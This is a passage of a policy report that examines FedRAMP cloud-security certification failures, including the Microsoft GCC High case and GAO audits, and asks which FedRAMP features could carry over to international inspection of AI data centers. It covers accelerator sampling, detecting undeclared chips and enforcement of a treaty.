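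According to ProPublica, the intruders had entered GCC, a lower-cost version of GCC High that FedRAMP had certified. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal security requirements did not consistently call for sound practices in managing keys or issuing tokens. An assessor could therefore have tested every required control properly and still passed the service. The problem was different in the GCC High review, where FedRAMP asked the right question but did not get an answer.

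The Board therefore recommended changes to FedRAMP as well as to Microsoft:

- FedRAMP should regularly re-examine older certifications, giving priority to services that many agencies use or that hold especially valuable data. It should add requirements for their critical parts, such as login systems.
- Government security experts should carry out special reviews of certified services in especially high-impact situations. FedRAMP should use the results when it decides whether a certification continues.
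- FedRAMP should set up a technical group to advise it on security practices and monitoring.
- Providers should give customers logs of all access to sensitive data, including access by the provider's own staff, at no extra charge.
- NIST should keep updating its sets of controls as threats change, and consult FedRAMP about incidents at cloud providers.

The Board also wanted CISA to check every year which of its recommended practices the major providers had adopted, and to publish the results, including any company's refusal to answer. This would let agencies compare Microsoft, Amazon and Google directly.

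Special reviews would fill the largest gap, because a yearly assessment checks a service against a fixed list of requirements, and attackers are not limited to that list. Free logs would probably bring the quickest benefit. The State Department's alarm relied on detailed logs that came with its more expensive license, so agencies with cheaper licenses could not have built it. By the time of the review, Microsoft had stopped charging extra for those logs.

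Board member Rob Joyce wrote after publication that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). In January 2024, however, Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government has linked to Russian intelligence, had read sensitive corporate email. It later found that this group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Board did not investigate that intrusion, but saw it as another sign that Microsoft had not yet given security enough priority.

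### The evidence on Amazon and Google

FedRAMP reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided the kind of encryption detail that Microsoft did not. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who had worked with all three companies, said that Amazon and Google had built their cloud systems from the ground up. This would make it easier for them to diagram the path their data takes, because the data would pass through fewer old systems.

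The Board's account also favors Google and Amazon. Google changed its login system to record, as far as possible, every credential it issues in a database, so it can recognize a forged credential by the missing record. It also replaces keys automatically where possible. In the Amazon system the Board describes, a customer's software signs each request separately, and the signature is valid only for that action. A thief who copied a signed request to read a file could repeat that request but could not use the signature to delete the file or open another.

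Google made its changes after attackers broke into its systems in 2009, in a campaign that also hit more than two dozen other companies. Security researchers connect that campaign to the group that later entered Exchange Online. Google appears to have learned more from the attack than Microsoft did from watching it, but Google was still not immune to attack.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence against Microsoft. The reviewers' comments are recollections, and ProPublica does not describe the diagrams or say whether they revealed any problems. The Board cites briefings by Amazon and Google for its descriptions of their systems and does not report testing those systems. Microsoft's mistaken explanation of the stolen key stood for months before outsiders got it corrected, which is a good reason not to rely on any company's description of itself. The two sources also overlap, because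 Sager was a member of the Board.

ProPublica and the Board both investigated Microsoft and dealt with Amazon and Google only in passing. Neither describes how FedRAMP reviewed AWS or Google Cloud, what assessors privately thought of them, who maintains their systems or how quickly they repair weaknesses. The lack of a comparable scandal at Amazon or Google might mean that they are more secure, or that nobody has looked as closely. Even at Microsoft, the 2023 intrusion came to light only because a customer noticed it.

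Amazon and Google therefore seem to have documented their encryption better and designed their login systems more carefully than Microsoft. The evidence does not support a general ranking of the three, and it does not show how well any of them guards its data centers.

### Audits of the agencies

For *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), GAO surveyed the 24 largest federal agencies, which are supposed to oversee these services, and received answers from 47 cloud providers. The agencies' FedRAMP authorizations rose from 390 to 926 in the two years to July 2019. But 15 of the agencies also used cloud services that had not gone through the program, and one reported 90 of them. OMB had required agencies to use FedRAMP since 2014 but did not check whether they were complying.

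Some of the reasons were practical. Officials said they could not find a certified service that met their needs, or that providers would not pay for certification without more federal customers. One agency had authorized a service itself because FedRAMP's process was taking so long.

GAO also examined ten agency systems that relied on certified cloud services. These reviews covered the agencies' own share of the security work, such as deciding who may log in. Nine of the ten security plans did not fully describe the controls, and only three of the ten assessment reports summarized all the relevant test results. GSA itself left out the results for 17 controls in its report on one system.

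FedRAMP had received letters authorizing the cloud service for only three of the ten systems. Without these letters, FedRAMP may not know which agencies to warn when a provider has a security incident or loses its certification.

In January 2024, GAO reported that nine agencies still used services outside the program, down from 15, though OMB was still not adequately monitoring compliance. A 2023 GAO audit found that the Department of Agriculture had only partly carried out continuous monitoring for each of the three systems examined.

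GAO's *Cybersecurity* (June 2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems, two of them at the Department of Transportation. The Department of Veterans Affairs could not show that it collected and read access logs for either of its systems, although its own policy required it to collect them. Logs of this kind had exposed the Exchange Online intrusion.

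In the same audit, agencies showed that they had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for six of the eight systems. This is better than FedRAMP's complaints about continuous monitoring might suggest, though eight systems are too few to represent the government. One of the two exceptions was at the State Department, whose staff had caught the 2023 intrusion, so an agency that monitors one service well evidently may not do the same for another.

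GAO withheld the names of the systems because the information was sensitive, so the audit cannot show whether agencies oversee Azure better or worse than AWS or Google Cloud.

### Why these cases do not give a breach rate

None of these investigations and audits compares how often intruders break into certified and uncertified services. The closest evidence is from GAO's 2019 survey, in which eleven agencies said FedRAMP had made their data more secure, ten said security had stayed the same, and one said it had become worse because the agency had lost control and insight after moving its data to the cloud. Two did not answer. These are the opinions of officials, who have some reason to think well of a certified service if they chose it.

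Comparing breach rates could easily mislead, because a certified service could have more recorded breaches than an uncertified one even if it were harder to break into. Certified services hold government data, so foreign intelligence agencies have more reason to attack them. These services may also be watched more closely, so more of their breaches may be detected. If the State Department had bought the cheaper license, the 2023 intrusion would have lasted longer and might never have appeared in any statistics.

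Individual cases are better evidence of how the process can fail. The GCC High documents show that FedRAMP certified a product its own reviewers felt unable to assess, and why. They cannot show how many other certified services have similar gaps, because ProPublica chose the case for its importance, not at random.

FedRAMP could estimate how often assessors miss serious weaknesses by using backchecks like those in Gujarat. Suppose second teams retested 50 randomly chosen certified services and found that the original assessor had missed a serious weakness in ten. The best estimate would be that assessors miss something serious in 20 percent of services, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33 percent. A larger sample could show whether some assessors miss more than others. FedRAMP would learn little about AWS, Azure and Google Cloud from a random sample because they are only three companies,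 so it would have to retest each one directly.

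## Which features could serve international inspection of AI data centers

An inspector checking an international agreement on AI would visit many of the same companies as a FedRAMP assessor. The assessor checks whether a service protects federal data, while the inspector would have to establish that a country's declared accelerators (chips built for training and running AI models) are present, that their use stays within agreed limits, and that the country has no undeclared ones.

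### The inspector's task

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which owners of large computing clusters would first confidentially declare what they own and what they run on it. Inspectors would then check that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large cluster went undeclared. Work counts as large-scale if it takes thousands of high-end AI chips several months, so a university with 50 chips would have nothing to declare.

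An inspection system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a government that wants to cheat will pick the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors watch every declared data center closely but never look for hidden ones, such a government will build a hidden one.

Counting chips is the easiest part of inspecting an AI data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today, although it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

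Checking what the chips did is much harder. An agreement might cap the computation used to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses such a cap as a stand-in for better rules, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write them.

Suppose an operator declares 50,000 accelerators. Over 30 days they can supply 36 million chip-hours. If the declared training runs account for 30 million, the inspector has to find out what happened to the other 6 million, which is equivalent to more than 8,000 accelerators running all month. Those accelerators may have been idle, or the operator may have used them to train a model it had not declared.

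Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check what a data center's chips are doing. Sensors could record how much power the chips draw, since idle chips use less. Devices on the network could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of a declared training run on chips they trust and see whether they get about the same result. None of these methods can be relied on yet, and all of them risk exposing an AI company's most valuable secrets.

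*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting those secrets with a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. The operator's equipment would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for the data it processed. The operator would later supply the real data inside the neutral center, where software would check that the data matched the code and complied with the rule, and only the result would leave the building.

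Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Harack (2026) later argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the equipment, much of which nobody has built or tested under attack. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security chip that had a high security certification.

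None of these works is modeled on FedRAMP. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through that agency's methods one at a time. The comparisons below are therefore inferences from how FedRAMP works, not proposals by these authors.

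### One inspection for many parties

FedRAMP lets 40 agencies rely on one assessment of a service. Sharing assessments would be even more useful under a treaty, because every visit by foreign inspectors is a security risk as well as an expense. An operator might accept one inspection team each quarter, but not separate teams from 40 countries.

A treaty would need an almost completely different list of requirements. Of the 322 controls in FedRAMP's Class C baseline, it could borrow those on inventories, door access and system logs, but it would have little use for most of the others, such as those on how employees log in. It would also need requirements that FedRAMP leaves out, such as automatic tracking of each component's location, which would be one of the most important for an inspector trying to establish where 50,000 accelerators are.

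FedRAMP's boundary is even less suitable. It covers systems that handle federal data, so it normally excludes a cluster that a provider uses only to train its own models. A FedRAMP assessor could assess a building flawlessly without entering the hall that a treaty inspector would need to see.

A treaty boundary should instead be defined by the hardware. It could cover every accelerator above an agreed performance level in a building, whoever owns or rents it. The operator should also have to list the rooms and equipment it considers outside the boundary and explain why. Baker and colleagues mention a further safeguard from nuclear inspection. Inspectors check a building's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

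The certifications AI developers already benefit from would not help much, for the same reason. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop AI models and run certified clouds. By mid-2025, agencies could also use OpenAI's models through Azure Government and Anthropic's through AWS GovCloud, both certified at High. These certifications cover the service that answers an agency's questions. They may include useful evidence about guards and badges at the buildings where the model runs, but they do not establish where the developer trained the model, on how many accelerators, or under what limits.

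Sharing results would also be harder than in FedRAMP. US agencies must presume that an existing assessment is adequate, and they can do so because they all belong to one government. Even so, FedRAMP certified GCC High on a package its own reviewers thought incomplete. Neither China nor the United States would accept a report on the other's data centers just because a firm from that country had signed it. Each party would need to see how the inspectors chose their sample and what they found, even if the operator's secrets stayed in the neutral data center.

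A treaty should adopt the single shared inspection, but with its own requirements and a physical boundary.

### Accredited inspectors from more than one country

FedRAMP's assessors must meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. The requirements A2LA lists for them also include the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation's (ILAC) guide to applying that standard. Through ILAC, accreditation bodies in different countries examine one another and agree to accept one another's accreditations. For example, if a Brazilian body accredits an inspection firm, a customer in Japan can rely on that accreditation without examining the firm again.

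This would be a good starting point for a treaty. Each party could nominate inspection firms that its own accreditor had examined, and the other parties would know that the examination followed a common standard. The parties would add a technical supplement, as A2LA does for FedRAMP with R311, to cover subjects such as identifying accelerators and detecting tampering.

FedRAMP does not use mutual recognition for its assessors. Under the rules in force since July 2026, assessors need A2LA accreditation and must report foreign interests. A treaty would need foreign inspectors, because the other parties would not trust a team made up only of the host's citizens. The parties could still require inspectors to declare their interests to all parties, and could let each host reject a limited number of inspectors.

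Hosts would also have to guard against inspectors who steal secrets or damage equipment. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times, according to Baker and colleagues. Microsoft's use of digital escorts shows that this protects the host only if the escort understands what the visitor is doing.

A more serious limit of mutual recognition is that accreditation can show that a firm is competent and has rules against conflicts of interest, but not that it would resist its own government. A government that wanted to hide 5,000 accelerators could put pressure on both the inspection firm and the accreditor. The parties should therefore use mixed teams, so that falsifying a report would require people from rival countries to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest a related compromise, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries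 to conduct interviews.

The inspected company should not choose or pay its inspector. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this. Paying inspectors from a treaty fund and assigning them at random would avoid the problem from the start. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of safety audits of leading AI developers. It calls for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and waiting periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. FedRAMP's recognition rules require a waiting period only when a firm that has advised on a service wants to assess it.

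Brundage and colleagues also recommend an accreditation program for AI auditors and a nonprofit body to oversee those auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The program would need to be built almost from nothing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the US government has no system for accrediting outside auditors even to check compliance with its own chip export controls, a narrower task than treaty inspection.

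FedRAMP's practical exam, in which a team looks for faults in a simulated cloud service, may be the most useful part to copy. A treaty body could fill a hall with real and fake servers, swap some labels, leave a few machines off the inventory, and approve only the inspection teams that found the discrepancies. This would show a team's ability better than its certificates would, and the treaty's parties could design the exam together.

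### Checking declared accelerators by random sample

FedRAMP requires providers to keep an inventory, and an inspector would start from a similar list of serial numbers. If the list had 50,000 accelerators, checking each one would take a long time. Random sampling would greatly reduce the work, if done properly.

Let *p* be the share of declared accelerators that are absent or misdescribed, and *n* the number of random checks. One check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* checks find nothing wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one problem is therefore:

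P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the accelerators (500 of them) are absent or misdescribed, an inspector who makes 300 checks has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, because the probability that every check comes back clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is ln 0.05 divided by ln (1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction absent or misdescribed. For 1 percent, this gives about 298. The formula assumes that the inspector might check the same accelerator twice, and avoiding repeats improves the odds very slightly.

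The size of the sample depends mainly on the share of problems and hardly at all on the length of the list. These are the figures for 50,000 accelerators when the inspector avoids repeats:

| Absent or misdescribed | Share of the list | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 percent | 29 |
| 2,000 | 4 percent | 74 |
| 500 | 1 percent | 298 |
| 50 | 0.1 percent | about 2,900 |

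Baker and colleagues are concerned with violations that use thousands of chips, which an inspector could detect at a single site with quite small samples. But a government could spread such a violation over many sites. If it had 20 data centers with 50,000 accelerators each and took 100 from every one, it would have 2,000 for a secret cluster, but only 0.2 percent of the national list would be missing. The inspectors would then need about 1,500 checks, or 75 per site. With 75 checks at only one site, they would have a 14 percent chance of finding a missing accelerator.

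The calculation holds only if the inspector picks the sample at random, after the operator has committed to the list. If the operator picked the sample, it could choose all 300 from the 49,500 that were in order, leaving no chance of finding a problem. FedRAMP's 2026 assessment rules do not prevent this, because they let the provider use representative samples and do not require random ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a better procedure for detecting tampering, in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and the operator must give access to them. It also recommends randomly timed visits at short notice.

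Short notice matters because accelerators are portable. With a week's warning, an operator could bring in borrowed machines for the inspection. Inspectors could also guard against this by visiting several sites on the same day or banning transfers during an inspection.

Inspectors must also use a check that cannot be faked, so reading labels is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the charges, the equipment had already left when inspectors arrived, and the conspirators had set up non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

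If fakes fooled the inspector half the time, 300 checks would have only a 78 percent chance of finding a problem, and if fakes always worked, no number of checks would find one.

A stronger check would use a secret key that many advanced AI chips contain. The inspector would send the chip a new random number, and the chip would sign it with the key. A plastic replica could not sign the number, but a replica with a network connection might pass it to the real chip in another country and relay the reply. The inspector can guard against this by timing the reply. If it arrives 2 milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. The method still fails if somebody has extracted the key, so the inspector should open some of the servers as well.

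For sites that inspectors cannot easily reach, Avellar and Grunewald propose asking the owner to send in chips chosen at random by serial number. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Under a treaty, a neutral office could receive them. Meeting the deadline would show that a chip had been in the right country, but not that it had been in the declared building.

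Even an honest list will contain some errors. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing center in which about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, an operator with 50,000 accelerators would replace about 225 a year, or 19 a month. If the list were a month old, roughly one inspection in ten would find a harmless replacement. The inspector should ask for the repair record and the broken chip before accusing anyone.

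FedRAMP's requirement for an accurate, regularly updated inventory is well worth copying. Its sampling rules are not.

### Accelerators missing from the list

Sampling from a list of declared accelerators cannot detect undeclared ones, however large the sample, because a machine that is not on the list cannot be selected. Even if all 50,000 declared accelerators passed every test, the inspector would not know whether others existed. FedRAMP has the same problem with forgotten servers, but those are usually mistakes. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would also have to account for governments that leave machines off the list on purpose.

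Avellar and Grunewald explain that the IAEA's early inspections relied heavily on routine checks at individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a broader range of information about each country.

Inspectors could look for missing accelerators by comparing manufacturers' records with a country's declarations. If manufacturers recorded sending 60,000 accelerators to a country that declares 50,000, inspectors could ask about the other 10,000 even if they didn't know where to look. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. This would work best for new chips, because millions are already in use and many of those have passed through small resellers that would be hard to trace.

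Inspectors could also visit suspicious buildings, guided by satellite images or news reports. Baker and colleagues treat such visits as a supplement, because a government could put a data center underground or disguise it as another kind of facility. It could also spread the computing work over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will eventually reduce efficiency only slightly, so they want rules and inspections to cover small data centers too.

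National intelligence agencies would therefore be important. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But a government may not want to reveal how it knows about a hidden site, and other countries may not believe its claim without evidence.

Employees are another source of information. A large secret AI project would need many people, since papers on leading models list hundreds of contributors or more (for example, 287 for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini). Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards, and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer cannot easily silence someone who wants to talk. A government could still rely on a small, closely watched group, and AI systems may reduce the number of people it needs.

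FedRAMP's methods would barely help inspectors find undeclared machines. Its assessors examine services that providers submit and have no reason to search for others. GAO learned that agencies were using services outside the program by asking them. A treaty would need a separate system for finding undeclared accelerators. Without one, even thorough inspections of declared sites could give false confidence.

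### Reports between visits

FedRAMP's monthly and quarterly reports would be a useful model for a treaty. A yearly visit shows where accelerators are on one day, but an operator could use them for something else the rest of the year. Regular reports would let inspectors compare each list of accelerators with purchases, repairs and earlier lists. US export rules already have a similar requirement. Companies with a special authorization to receive AI chips at approved data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

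The main change from FedRAMP would be who produces the evidence. Under FedRAMP, the provider runs its own scans and now rates its own weaknesses. This is reasonable when most providers want to keep intruders out and the government mainly has to worry about carelessness. Under a treaty, the cloud company, its customer and the government might all be hiding the same violation. Baker and colleagues design their checks for that case, so the checks can't rely on the provider's own records.

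Earlier proposals gave providers a larger role. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies help secure AI systems, record who used large amounts of computing power, check customers' activities, and cut off those who broke the rules. A US executive order, since revoked, was then set to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models.

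Heim and colleagues argued that providers already had much of the information they needed. Providers record how much computing a customer uses, and some technical details of how the hardware behaves, for billing and maintenance. They could probably estimate from these records whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. They would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data it had used or whether it had run a particular safety test.

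This approach makes sense for a government regulating companies in its own country, especially when the cloud provider and the AI developer are separate companies. It is much weaker when they are the same company, as when Google trains Gemini in its own data centers. In an agreement between rival countries, inspectors could use provider records to help decide where to look, but not to establish whether a country was complying.

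Inspectors would need to collect some evidence themselves. They could install cameras in tamper-evident cases, as the IAEA does, or power sensors that both sides had examined. The host would worry that the devices were being used to spy, and the inspectors would worry that the host had altered them. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and deploy suitable devices after perhaps only several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues expect precise monitoring to need a device for nearly every chip, or millions in all, although one per rack would be enough if the parties accepted larger errors.

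Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how far the auditor can rule out deception. They recommend that ordinary leading AI developers start at the lowest of four levels, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. FedRAMP's reports, however frequent, are closer to the bottom of this scale because the provider supplies most of the evidence. A treaty between countries that distrust each other would need audits near the top.

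Two details of FedRAMP's reporting are worth keeping. In the older plan of action, the provider records when it first found each weakness and is not allowed to change the date. A treaty should apply the same rule to discrepancies, so that an operator could not present a two-year-old gap in its inventory as a recent clerical error. FedRAMP also requires assessors to record who has handled evidence, so that nobody can alter the evidence unnoticed. This would be even more important if two governments later disagreed about what an inspector had found.

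FedRAMP's rules on changes would need to be stricter for a treaty. A provider can now make a significant change after giving notice, because the government wants security improvements to happen quickly. If an operator moved 10,000 accelerators and reported it afterwards, inspectors might never confirm where the chips had been in the meantime. The operator should give notice before a large move and let inspectors check the chips at both sites. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. By that standard, an inspection result should expire when the operator expands the building, even if the next visit is months away.

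### What the three providers have agreed to

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have let outside assessors examine their services for years. This shows that a very large cloud company can keep inventories, report on a schedule, and give outsiders accounts, documents and access to staff without stopping its business. It would therefore be hard to believe an operator that claimed all inspection was technically impossible.

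FedRAMP does not show that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would accept treaty inspectors. They choose their FedRAMP assessors, negotiate the price and know roughly what the assessor will test. They accept assessment so that they can sell to federal agencies, and a provider that dislikes the terms can give up those sales and keep its other customers. A treaty could not let companies drop out in this way, because the company that refused inspection might be the one breaking the rules.

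Microsoft did not give FedRAMP's reviewers the encryption diagrams they requested for GCC High, although the reviewers worked for its own government, which was also a major customer. Inspectors from a rival country could have more trouble, because they would have less influence over the company and would ask about more sensitive things, such as how it trains its best models.

Governments could offer other rewards. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make safety audits a condition of public contracts, especially for AI in health and defense. This would extend the incentive that already works for FedRAMP, but it would only affect companies that want those contracts. A US requirement would not motivate a Chinese developer, for example, because it has no federal sales to lose.

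Access to chips might work better as an incentive internationally. The special export authorization already offers easier access to US chips in exchange for reporting, and a treaty could do the same on a larger scale. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how exported chips were used, it might replace some of its bans on whole countries with narrower rules. American chip companies could then sell more, and foreign buyers would have a reason to admit inspectors. The offer would not appeal to countries that can make good enough chips themselves.

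The main reason for a government to accept inspection is that its rivals accept it too. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, although this could have helped the other side choose targets. A US government that wanted to inspect Chinese data centers would have to open American ones on similar terms, and would probably have to compel its companies to cooperate.

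That would demand much more than FedRAMP ever has. The three providers' experience would make inspections easier once governments had agreed to them, but it is weak evidence that governments will agree.

### Losing a certification and breaking a treaty

FedRAMP's most severe penalty is to revoke a service's certification. Agencies may then stop using the service, and the provider loses business, but it can still operate its data centers and serve other customers. Revocation could ruin a small company that sells mainly to the government. It would be costly but survivable for Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and would also hurt agencies that depend on the service.

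A treaty body would have no certification worth revoking, because a government that had secretly trained a forbidden military system would hardly care that its data center was removed from a list of approved sites. Baker and colleagues write that other countries could instead stop complying themselves, impose sanctions, restrict chip exports, or withdraw security guarantees and shared AI benefits. At the extreme, those countries could launch cyberattacks or military strikes.

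These penalties are far more severe, but they also hurt the countries that impose them. If one country responds to a violation by dropping its own limits, the agreement may collapse, and sanctions reduce trade for both sides. Governments may therefore hesitate to impose them, as FedRAMP hesitated to refuse GCC High when doing so would have disrupted agencies that already used it. Baker and colleagues hope the threats would deter violations, so that nobody would have to carry them out. A government will be deterred only if it expects the inspectors to catch it and the other parties to act.

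Most findings would be much more ambiguous than the discovery of a secret military system. For example, an inspector might find that three accelerators in a sample of 300 are missing, and the operator might say they are being repaired. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the issue, then demand more intrusive checks. If doubts remain, the parties could demand a temporary pause in the cluster's work or impose partial penalties.

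FedRAMP's older monitoring rules are a useful precedent for these early steps because they include graded responses and numerical triggers. A treaty could set similar triggers in advance for missing accelerators or unexplained computing time. Without them, the parties would argue about each case, giving the operator time to move the evidence. But evidence of deliberate deception should lead immediately to a severe response, which FedRAMP's suggested triggers do not require.

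The parties would also have to decide whom to blame for a violation. A company might cheat without its government's knowledge, or a customer might mislead the company. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice before international inspectors do. Other parties could then treat a promptly reported violation as the customer's or the company's offense, and suspect a company or government that stayed silent of taking part.

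FedRAMP separates certification from an agency's own decision to accept the risk, and that separation would work well for AI data centers. In nuclear inspection, the IAEA likewise judges whether a country has complied and mostly leaves enforcement to governments. An AI inspectorate should report how many accelerators it checked, how it chose them and what it could not examine, and governments would then decide how to respond. FedRAMP has never had to punish a country, so it offers little guidance on designing proportionate responses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves that problem to future research.
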